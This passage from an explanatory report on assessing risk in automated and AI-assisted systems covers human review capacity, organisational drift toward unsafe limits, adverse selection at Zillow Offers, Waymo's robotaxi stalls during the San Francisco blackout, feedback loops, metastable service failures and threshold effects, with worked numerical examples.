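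Human checks can also work well alongside AI. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored the scans and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 percent fewer readings.

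The trial's design is much stronger than the Polish study's. It also helped that a radiologist still read every scan, so nobody was just monitoring the software. But the trial measured how well radiologists and software did together while the software was working, so a hospital can't learn from it how many cancers the radiologists would catch if a new type of scanner made the scores unreliable.

### Evidence on review capacity

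Reviewers can keep their skill and still have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their output of code changes within a year by using AI. A colleague normally reviews each change before it goes into the product. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

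The percentages in the study give a rough picture of what happened to the extra work:

| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes with a written comment grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each person had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, although some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading. Automated review expanded to make up the difference, from about 19 percent of changes to 84 percent.

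The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Automated review may be good enough for most changes. To find out, the company would need to measure how often the reviewing software misses the same faults as the software that wrote the code.

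*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that the growing volume of code to review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. But developers also said that AI review improved quality and speed, and some used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Using AI to prioritise changes is a sensible way to ration careful review, provided somebody also checks a random sample of those the AI ranked as safe.

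### Questions for an organisation that relies on a human check

A human check needs time, information, skill, authority and a manageable number of cases. Most organisations will claim to provide all five, so an assessor should ask for records of what reviewers did.

| Condition | Question | Evidence that counts | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does the person have between the first warning and the last moment when acting would help? | Timed drills that begin without notice during ordinary work | A manual stating that operators can intervene at any time |
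| Information | What can the person see that does not come from the system under review? | Cases in which a reviewer used another source to overrule the system | An explanation written by the same model |
| Skill | When did the person last do the task unaided, and how well? | Recent unaided results beside older ones | A training certificate |
| Authority | Who last stopped the system, and what happened to that person? | A log of stops, including mistaken ones that nobody punished | A policy that anyone may stop it |
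| Number of cases | How many cases arrived in the busiest hour, and how long did each get? | Time stamps from that hour | Average monthly workload |

Uber's car would have failed a check of whether the operator had enough time to intervene, because its alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop even with full braking. A person also takes time to switch from monitoring to controlling (Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020), so drills should start while the operator is busy with an ordinary task.

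Human supervisors need the authority to stop the whole operation as well as to intervene in a single case. Uber's operator could take the wheel at any time, but Macrae reports that operators and other staff could not halt the testing programme if they had a safety concern. An operator who kept having to correct the same fault could therefore protect her own car but not the others.

An operator's workload can be too large to manage, as when a power cut in San Francisco led many of Waymo's driverless cars to send requests for help to its remote assistants at once. A workload can also be too small, because an operator who has nothing to do for hours will probably stop paying attention. The organisation should give that person regular work on real cases or a shorter shift.

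Organisations often cite the share of decisions that reviewers change, but this figure is ambiguous. If reviewers change 10 decisions in 1,000, the model may make few errors or the reviewers may miss many of them. The organisation can find out by planting errors. Suppose it plants 50 and the reviewers find 20, or 40 percent. If they find real errors at the same rate, the 10 they corrected were 40 percent of about 25, and they missed about 15. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Planting errors also gives reviewers practice, but the organisation must make sure that no planted error reaches a customer or patient.

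Human supervision works only if all five conditions hold. A skilled reviewer with good information and full authority can't help if the alarm comes too late. If an organisation can't show that all five hold during a disturbance, its analysts should recalculate the risk for that period as if nobody were checking.

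## Checking what incentives do to the margin

Each of the five conditions for a human check costs money, and an organisation can usually spend a little less on any of them without anything going wrong that month. The same is true of spare servers, testing time and maintenance. An assessor who finds a comfortable margin in the design documents therefore has to check how much of it is left.

### Drift towards the limit

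Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured daily work as movement inside a space with three limits: the point where the organisation goes bankrupt, the point where staff have more work than they will accept, and the point where the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both changes push the work towards the limit of safe operation. People also vary how they work from day to day, so an ordinary variation may eventually take them across it.

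Managers see costs and staff feel their workload every week, but often nobody can see the limit of safe operation. Rasmussen argues that several layers of protection make this limit harder to see, because when one layer fails the others hold and nothing happens. How much safety margin one department can safely give up then depends on how much other departments have already given up.

The invented bank could drift like this in two steps. Its fraud screening stopped when the share of transfers going to new accounts reached 9 percent, and the ordinary share was 4 percent. Suppose the fraud team raises the score needed for clearance, to catch more fraud, which lowers the stopping point to 7 percent. The marketing department then pays customers to open new accounts, which raises the ordinary share to 6 percent. Either change alone would have left a margin of three points, enough to absorb the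 two-point jump in the share that happens on about two days a year, but together they leave a margin of one. Each department watches its own change for a month, sees no harm and reports a success, and the bank stops the next time the share jumps.

Pressure to save money can also be a common cause, since one round of cuts may weaken every layer of protection in the same year. In Rasmussen's view, court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl describe a steady shift under cost pressure, not a coincidence of independent failures. Before the Zeebrugge ferry capsized, people in different parts of the shipping company made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers and schedules, and none of them could easily have seen the combined effect during their daily work.

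Rasmussen doubted that adding margin would help much, because people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people learn to work near it.

Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from accidents, so it can't show how many organisations under the same pressure stay safe. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. This suggests the mechanism is coherent, but an assessor still has to find out whether a particular organisation has drifted.

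### Getting used to warning signs

The workers Rasmussen describes cannot see the limit, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, studied people who did see warning signs. She used "normalisation of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to accept a degraded state as normal because it has had no immediate visible consequences. As Kroll and colleagues recount, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching below the rockets' designed temperature range raised the risk of failure. Because of pressures at NASA and its contractor, the launch went ahead despite the warnings, and a rubber seal failed in the cold.

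A run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. If a damaged part has survived 20 flights, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven per flight, at 95 percent confidence. If the next flight is colder than any of those 20, even that figure may be too low.

The same thing can happen to a data check. Suppose a nightly program warns a team whenever more than 1 percent of the rows going into a model are incomplete. One week the figure is 2 percent and the model seems fine, so the team raises the limit to 3 percent, and some months later to 5. The warnings have stopped, but nobody has tested how many incomplete rows the model can tolerate. Researchers call some organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents "high-reliability organisations". These organisations try to treat small irregularities, such as a rise in incomplete rows, as information about the state of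 the system.

### Targets as couplings

Targets can couple two parts of a system that share no code. Suppose a lender pays its website team a bonus for completed loan applications. The team pre-fills the income box with a typical figure, £30,000, which applicants can correct. More people now finish the form, but some who earn £22,000 are in a hurry and don't change the figure. The credit model, which engineers trained on incomes applicants had typed in themselves, approves more loans. The website and credit teams both look successful until borrowers start to default a year later.

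A diagram of the software would show the form and the model, but probably not the bonus. An assessor should therefore ask whose pay or target depends on each input to a model.

People outside the organisation also adapt. If borrowers learn that a loan for home improvements is cheaper than one for a holiday, more of them will claim to be renovating. Researchers call it performative prediction when a model's predictions change the outcomes it is meant to predict.

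### When sellers accept only the overestimates

An organisation that uses a model to make offers can lose money even when the model's estimates are correct on average. This can happen when the people receiving the offers have information the model lacks and choose which offers to accept. Economists call this adverse selection.

Suppose a company uses a model to make instant offers for homes. It receives 100 requests, all for homes that would resell for $300,000. The owners know this, but a quick sale is worth $12,000 to them, so they will accept $288,000 or more. The model estimates 20 of the homes at each of five values, from $280,000 to $320,000, so its average estimate is correct. The company can offer $10,000 less than each estimate, or offer the full estimate to win more sellers. The table shows its profit or loss per home before running costs.

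| Model's estimate | Offer is $10,000 below the estimate | Offer equals the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $280,000 | Seller refuses | Seller refuses |
| $290,000 | Seller refuses | $10,000 profit |
| $300,000 | $10,000 profit | No profit or loss |
| $310,000 | No profit or loss | $10,000 loss |
| $320,000 | $10,000 loss | $20,000 loss |
| All 100 requests | Buys 60 homes and breaks even | Buys 80 homes and loses $400,000 |

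If every owner had accepted the lower offer, the company would have made $1 million with the same model. It breaks even because the owners of the underestimated homes keep them. When it raises its offers to attract more sellers, it buys 20 more homes and loses $400,000. If house prices fall by $10,000 before it can resell, the loss grows to $1.2 million.

An accuracy test on all 100 homes would not reveal this. The company has to compare the model's errors on accepted offers with its errors on refused ones, which is often possible because many owners who refuse later sell to somebody else.

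Real sellers know about damp walls and noisy neighbours. Zhang, Lu and Gui note in *iBuyer vs Agent* that companies making instant offers ("iBuyers") rely on what sellers report about a property, because a fast sale leaves no time for a thorough inspection. They identify this as a source of adverse selection.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, which runs the most visited US property website, started buying and reselling homes in 2018 under the name Zillow Offers, and announced on 2 November 2021 that it was closing the business. Chief executive Rich Barton and finance chief Allen Parker wrote in their letter to shareholders, quoted by WRAL TechWire, that they had wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". That meant forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. Their target was to stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

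On the Zillow Group (2021) earnings call that day, Barton said the business could be consistently profitable only on a large scale. His reputation was also at stake. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, he had vowed in 2019 to prove doubters wrong about its economics.

Parker explained on the call that Zillow decided to buy homes faster after a good first quarter in 2021. House prices were rising faster than it had forecast. In the second half of the year they rose much more slowly, and Zillow found it had paid more for many homes than it could expect to get back. The result per home went from 5.76 percent above break-even in the second quarter to an expected 5 to 7 percent below it in the fourth.

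Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator, gives the quarterly figures for the segment that included Zillow Offers:

| Quarter of 2021 | Revenue | Revenue minus cost of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $704 million | $60 million |
| Second | $777 million | $70 million |
| Third | $1,186 million | −$237 million |
| Fourth | $3,348 million | $16 million |

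Zillow's third-quarter loss includes a $304 million write-down on homes it still owned. Without the write-down, the loss would have been about $67 million, similar to the quarter before. Managers who judged the pricing by completed sales would therefore have seen little wrong. But Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so the mistake was building up in homes it had not yet sold.

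Renovation delays made the problem worse. Zillow had overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations, and labour was scarce, so homes waited longer for repair and resale. Barton acknowledged that longer holding times increase exposure to price changes. The labour shortage was therefore coupled to the pricing model, because the delays meant that the model's forecasts had to be accurate for a later date than planned.

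Zillow Group (2021) announced that it expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet taken over, and that it would cut about 25 percent of its staff. It later reported that the fourth-quarter losses on homes were smaller than expected. Fortune (2022) reported 2,000 lay-offs and a company loss of $528 million for the year.

Barton mainly blamed forecasting. He said he could have called the pandemic a freak event and adjusted the models, but that it would be naive to assume nothing like it would happen again. At 10 or 20 times the size, such an error might have endangered the whole company. He also pointed out that only about 10 percent of serious sellers accepted an offer.

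Outside analysts doubted the business itself. A commentary in Fortune (2021) argued that house prices are hard to forecast over so short a period. Stanford's business school reports that the failure did not surprise Amit Seru, one of its professors. Eleven months earlier he had co-written *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020), which used data from 2013 to 2018. The paper describes a conflict between making fast offers, which attract sellers, and valuing each home accurately.

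The evidence does not establish that informed sellers caused Zillow's losses. The low acceptance rate fits adverse selection, but it also fits offers that were too low for most people. Adverse selection alone would not easily explain why a profit turned into a loss within two quarters, whereas the slowdown in prices would. The two may have combined, as in the example above. To separate their effects, an analyst would need a list of all Zillow's offers, accepted and refused, with the prices those homes eventually sold for.

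Published accuracy figures could not have settled the matter either. Zillow reported in its filing a median error of 2.65 percent for its public estimates of homes on the market and 7.26 percent for other homes. On a $300,000 home, 7.26 percent is nearly $22,000. Independent errors of that size can cancel out over thousands of purchases, but a wrong forecast for the whole market does not cancel out, because it affects every home in the same direction. Adverse selection also prevents errors from cancelling.

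### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to MCAS. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's successful use in the KC-46 military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. After two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

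The tanker's record, like the Ariane 4 flights, was evidence only about the system that produced it. Developers of AI systems can also mistakenly rely on a record from different conditions, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model suggests refunds for a clerk to approve, and the company later lets it pay them directly. The model is as accurate as before, but errors the clerk would have caught now cost the company money.

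### Who knew beforehand

Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the risks behind famous disasters but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. Perrow held that in a normal accident the failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. Both can be right about the same accident if people knew about the parts but not the combination. At Three Mile Island, three of the four things that failed had failed before. Kroll and colleagues list that accident as a case of fragmented knowledge. They also write that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system, which is closer to Perrow's view than to their main claim.

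Kroll and colleagues' argument is also open to hindsight bias. If staff at a large company raise 500 concerns a year and one precedes an accident, that one will look obvious afterwards. Kroll and colleagues do not compare the concerns that preceded accidents with those that did not. The evidence is strongest for cases like Challenger, in which engineers named the specific danger before the launch.

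Silicon Valley Bank is their example of an organisation that rejected bad news. It held long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, while its customers could withdraw their deposits at short notice. When its risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in rates would reduce the bonds' value, the department changed the model's assumptions about income from deposits. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

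A bank can bring its reported loss back within its limit by changing an assumption about its customers, without changing anything it owns. Suppose the limit is a loss of $3 per $100 of bonds when rates rise by one point, and the bonds alone would lose $6. If the risk team assumes that customers will leave their low-interest deposits in place for two years, those deposits become worth $2 more to the bank when rates rise, so the net loss is $4, which is over the limit. If the team assumes four years instead, the deposits offset $4 and the reported loss falls to $2.

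The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also blamed the board and its own supervisors. Its review found that the bank had broken its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve, managers responded to the breach in April 2022 by changing their assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. That was only eleven months before the collapse, so Kroll and colleagues may be describing an earlier change, or one account may have the date wrong.

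The bank's risk staff had found the danger in the coupling between bonds and deposits, but the board saw less of it because of the measures it had chosen. Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that the bank's condition was obvious from the routine reports banks file with regulators, though he was speaking after the failure, when everyone knew which figures mattered. He also said that a serious run was likely only if uninsured depositors recognised the bank's true condition.

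The remedy for a hidden coupling therefore depends on who doesn't know about it. If nobody knows, the organisation needs more analysis and testing. If an engineer knows but the decision-maker doesn't, the engineer needs a way to reach them. If the decision-maker knows and carries on anyway, somebody else needs the power to intervene.

### What an assessor can check

An assessor can begin by asking who has the authority to stop a release and when that person last used it. If nobody has stopped any of the last 50 releases, all 50 may have been good, or that person may be unable to stop one in practice. The test results help show which is true, because if a release failed a test and still went ahead, somebody must have approved it.

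It helps if the organisation agrees on the stopping rule beforehand. Kroll and colleagues describe how engineers who keep large websites running use an "error budget". For example, a service that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team stops releasing new features. Senior managers can often overrule the engineers, but they have to explain why in a written review. Appointing an official critic is a weaker safeguard. In experiments, such critics had little effect when colleagues saw their dissent as part of the procedure.

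The assessor also needs a list of the organisation's reserves, such as spare staff, computing capacity, testing time and cash, with their size at the design stage, a year ago and now. Someone should be able to produce the evidence that justified each cut. A test at the busiest expected load is good evidence, but a lack of incidents since the cut is poor evidence. The list should include relaxed alarm limits and more favourable assumptions, which can use up a margin just as a staff cut can. One person should add up the cuts across departments, because each department will have checked only its own.

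Finally, the assessor should ask to see the last unwelcome finding and check whether the organisation responded by changing the system or by changing the measurement. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. A company in that position could truthfully show an assessor that it had done the research. The assessor should therefore ask the people who made the finding, without their managers present, whether they would report it again.

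## Working out where decline turns abrupt

The size of a margin matters most when the system fails abruptly once the margin runs out. The invented bank stopped when the share of transfers going to new accounts rose from 8 to 9 percent. To estimate where a system will fail abruptly, an analyst needs to know what would cause the failure. Four mechanisms can cause it: a queue that grows faster than people or machines can serve it, a feedback loop that amplifies each disturbance, a fixed limit that many cases cross together, and a failure that spreads to parts that were still working.

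### Saturation

Suppose 20 people answer questions from a fleet of delivery robots. An answer takes 30 seconds on average, so the team can give 40 a minute. Questions arrive at random, so sometimes too many come at once and robots have to wait, even if the team gets fewer than 40 a minute on average.

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how long such waits last, for telephone exchanges, in the early twentieth century. In his formula, c is the number of helpers, s is the average time per case, and a is the average number of helpers who are busy (the arrival rate times s):

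```
A            = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)
P(must wait) = A / (A + sum of a^k / k! for k = 0 to c − 1)
average wait = P(must wait) × s / (c − a)
```

At 30 questions a minute, 15 helpers are busy on average. A robot then has a 16 percent chance of having to wait, and the average wait across all robots is about one second.

| Questions per minute | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 1 second |
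| 36 | 90% | 8 seconds |
| 38 | 95% | 23 seconds |
| 39.6 | 99% | 142 seconds |
| 44 | 110% | Grows without limit |

The wait grows fast near full load because the formula divides by c − a, the average number of idle helpers. That number is 5 at 75 percent load, 1 at 95 percent and 0.2 at 99 percent.

Above 100 percent of capacity, the backlog keeps growing. At 44 questions a minute, an overload of 10 percent, 4 more robots join the queue each minute than leave it. After ten minutes, 40 robots are waiting and a new one waits a full minute. If an answer is useful only within a minute, because the robot is blocking a pavement, the team still gives 40 answers a minute from then on, but all of them come too late.

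Erlang's formula assumes that questions arrive independently and that the load stays constant long enough for waits to settle. When robots all meet the same closed road, their questions don't arrive independently, so they will wait longer than the times in the table.

Waiting times also give less warning in a large team. With 200 helpers at 95 percent load, the average wait is still only about a second. The share of time helpers are busy is a better measure, because it rises steadily while the wait is still close to zero. Saturation shows up as waits that keep growing while the team completes cases at its full, constant speed.

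### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) gave this timeline in a filing with the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission:

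| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 PM | Lights go dark; the cars have no notable trouble for the first hours |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number; some cars stand waiting at junctions |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends the service |

The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive nine minutes before the suspension to say that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

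Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights, and Waymo says some resulted from congestion or other drivers' behaviour. In more than 96 percent of cases the car drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it.

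The effects were still serious. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo has not published how many assistants were on duty that day. Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), the company declined to disclose how often cars send requests for help or how many cars it has per assistant, calling these figures confidential. An outsider therefore can't calculate the load on the team.

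According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, that is about 20 crossings a minute. Even if every crossing had produced a request that took 30 seconds to answer, only about ten assistants would have been busy at a time, so the average rate doesn't explain the backlog. The requests must have come in a burst, taken much longer to answer, or reached only a few of the assistants. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike" but doesn't explain why it came at 5 PM. Dusk and evening traffic are possible reasons.

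The confirmation rule dated from the early days of the service. Waymo says it had worked in smaller outages but needed updating to match the company's current scale. The number of confirmation requests in a blackout depends on the number of cars multiplied by the number of dark traffic lights each one meets, so a tenfold increase in both would increase requests a hundredfold. A team that grows only in line with its ordinary workload will not keep up.

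Cars waiting for an answer also get in the way of other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures. He speculated that poor handling of the queue could have caused "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a shortage of assistants. If slower traffic leads to more requests, saturation becomes part of a feedback loop.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and a way to tell the cars when a whole region has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. The next disturbance may not resemble a blackout. Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) that the company paused its service in the city again in November 2026, this time because cars could not get through flooded streets. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco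 outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the wireless links the cars need to reach an assistant.

### Loops that settle and loops that grow

A feedback loop settles if each round multiplies a disturbance by a factor below 1, and grows if the factor is above 1.

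In lending, for example, a prediction can help cause the defaults it predicts. A bank that expects more defaults from a group of borrowers charges them more interest, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. Suppose the bank retrains its model every quarter on the latest results. The model predicts that 10 percent of a group will default, and 10 percent do. After a bad month, the prediction rises to 12 percent. The table shows what happens next if each extra percentage point in the prediction causes either 0.9 or 1.1 extra percentage points of actual defaults.

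| Retrainings since the bad month | Prediction if the factor is 0.9 | Prediction if the factor is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 23.5% |

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general condition under which repeated retraining settles. It uses three quantities:

- ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
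- β limits how much the slope of the loss (the penalty for errors that training minimises) can change when the data or the model change.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model.

Retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Each round then multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ, which corresponds to the 0.9 in the example. If ε ≥ γ/β, retraining may never settle, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it doesn't.

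Their proof requires a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which simple statistical models often have and large neural networks do not. They also tested retraining on a simulated lender. The simulation used real borrowers' records but a formula for their reactions, so it gives no estimate of ε for real borrowers.

A loop can settle on a bad outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the one that maximises the loss. A lender might settle on a model that predicts high default rates accurately because the lender's own interest rates cause them.

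A growing loop shows up as changes that get larger each round, either in the same direction or back and forth, although nothing outside the loop has changed. The growth can take a long time to become noticeable. In the table, the two predictions differ by only 0.4 points after one retraining.

The bank could measure the factor directly by raising the prediction by two points for a random half of a group and comparing defaults. With 10,000 borrowers in each half, chance alone would make the estimate uncertain by about 0.4 either way. To tell 0.9 from 1.1 with reasonable confidence, the bank would need nearly 20 times as many borrowers. It would also have to charge some people more for the sake of the test.

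### Services that stay down

Some computer services fail during a short disturbance and don't recover when it ends. Bronson and colleagues named these "metastable failures" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A program that gets no answer in time tries again, up to twice. A network fault then halves the server's capacity for a minute. Requests time out, the programs repeat them, and the load climbs towards 2,100 attempts a second. When the fault ends, the server can again handle 1,000 a second, but far more are arriving. Most attempts still time out, so the programs keep repeating them. The server stays overloaded even though new requests still arrive at 700 a second, a rate it handled easily before the fault.

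Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load at which a service is safe from this:

safe load = normal capacity / largest possible amplification

Two retries can at most triple the work, so this server is safe below 333 requests a second, though no load would be safe if programs could retry without limit. Between 333 and 1,000 requests a second, the server is vulnerable, meaning it works normally until a large enough trigger lasts long enough. Huang and colleagues also show that the server will recover if the amplification is below capacity divided by normal load when the trigger ends. Here that ratio is 1,000/700, or 1.43, so the trigger has to end before retries raise the load by 43 percent.

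Running in the vulnerable range is often reasonable, because staying out of it means leaving capacity idle, which for this server would be two thirds of the total. Caches, which keep copies of recent answers, give operators a similar reason to run there. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second, but a cache that answers 90 percent of requests lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database. They time out, so no answers come back to refill the cache.

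Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that appeared to be metastable. Adding one from Twitter gave them 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or an undiscovered bug, triggered about 45 percent. At least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade were metastable. The reports describe severe failures that companies chose to publish, and some were so short that the researchers had to use their judgement. The count therefore shows that metastable failures happen in many places, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

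At Twitter, engineers caused the failure by running a routine load test on a busy day. Longer queues used more memory, so the program spent more time clearing memory, which made the queues longer still. The engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes until the service restarted. By contrast, a database cluster that normally ran at 10 to 30 percent of its capacity recovered by itself from a very large disturbance.

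A metastable failure can be recognised because the service stays down after the trigger has gone. Engineers can easily miss this sign because they are looking for the trigger. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that the root cause is the loop that sustains the failure, since many different triggers can start the same failure. In more than half of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied, engineers had to reduce the load before the service recovered. Microsoft's restarted servers behaved similarly in November 2026.

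Analysts can look for the vulnerable range in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and stand-in services to predict when a service is vulnerable. This works for loops that somebody has thought to include in the model. Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown ones an open problem.

### The flash crash

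On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the trigger to one large sale, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. A trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows a share index. The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished within 20 minutes.

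High volume usually means plenty of buyers, which is why linking sales to it seems prudent, but volume also rises when traders buy contracts and quickly resell them. High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, did this on a large scale. The selling program's own sales therefore added to the volume that set its speed.

In a simplified calculation, this becomes dangerous when fast traders pass on each contract enough times. Suppose they do so m times within a minute of the program selling it. Each sale then adds 1 + m trades to the volume, and the program sells 9 percent of that number in the next minute, so the extra selling is multiplied by 0.09 × (1 + m) each minute. If m is 4, the factor is 0.45 and the extra selling dies out. If m is 11, the factor is 1.08 and selling speeds up each minute without any new reason to sell.

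*SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official report's warning that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large sales, especially when prices are moving fast. Another of the report's lessons is that automated selling and other trading programs can together quickly use up the supply of willing buyers. The trader's program might have looked harmless in a test against recorded prices, because the traders behind those prices could not react to it.

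### Fixed limits and switches

Many systems have thresholds at which their behaviour changes suddenly, such as a maximum file size, a spending cap or a score needed for approval. The quantity approaching a threshold may change slowly and smoothly. Whether the whole system fails abruptly depends on how many cases cross the threshold at the same time.

Suppose two insurers pay claims automatically when a model's score is high enough, and send the rest to staff. Both models' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.93. The first insurer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, and it pays claims above 0.90. The second insurer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and it pays claims above 0.78. Both thresholds are three standard deviations below the average, so each insurer sends about 0.13 percent of claims to staff. A new type of repair bill then lowers every score by the same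 amount.

| Fall in every score | First insurer: share sent to staff | Second insurer: share sent to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.26% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 0.47% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 0.82% |
| 0.04 | 84% | 1.4% |

In general, if F(x) is the share of scores below x on an ordinary day and every score falls by d, the share below the line t becomes F(t + d). This share rises abruptly if many scores lie just above the line. The first insurer is more fragile because its model's scores are so consistent, though that consistency may make the model look like the better one.

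The fall in scores also has to affect many claims together. If each claim's score instead rose or fell slightly and independently, the share sent to staff would settle at a new level and vary little from day to day.

Limits on size follow the same rule. Suppose a support assistant can take in 100,000 words at a time. If it reads each customer's past letters, errors start with the few customers who have the longest files and gradually become more common. If it also reads the company's price list with every question, and the list grows past 100,000 words, every question fails from then on. Cloudflare's feature limit caused the same kind of abrupt failure because every machine received the same file.

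A switch inside a feedback loop can prevent the loop from settling. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A traffic app might behave like this if it predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road, and no jam forms. After retraining on data from the clear road, the app predicts no jam, so drivers return and cause one, and each later retraining reverses the prediction again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common wherever people act only when a prediction passes a threshold.

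Analysts can recognise a fixed limit by an error rate that jumps from almost zero to almost 100%, often as some quantity passes a round number. Before the jump, performance may not show how close the system is to the limit. Analysts therefore have to list the fixed limits in the code, settings and supplier contracts, and track how much of each the system is using.

### Failures that pass their load on

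Suppose ten servers share the work equally, and each stops if it receives more than 100 requests a second. When one stops, the others take over its share. The number of failures the group can survive depends on how busy it was beforehand:

| Normal load per server | Failures the group survives | Load per server after one more failure |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 4 | 110 |
| 65 | 3 | 108 |
| 75 | 2 | 107 |
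| 85 | 1 | 106 |
| 95 | 0 | 106 |

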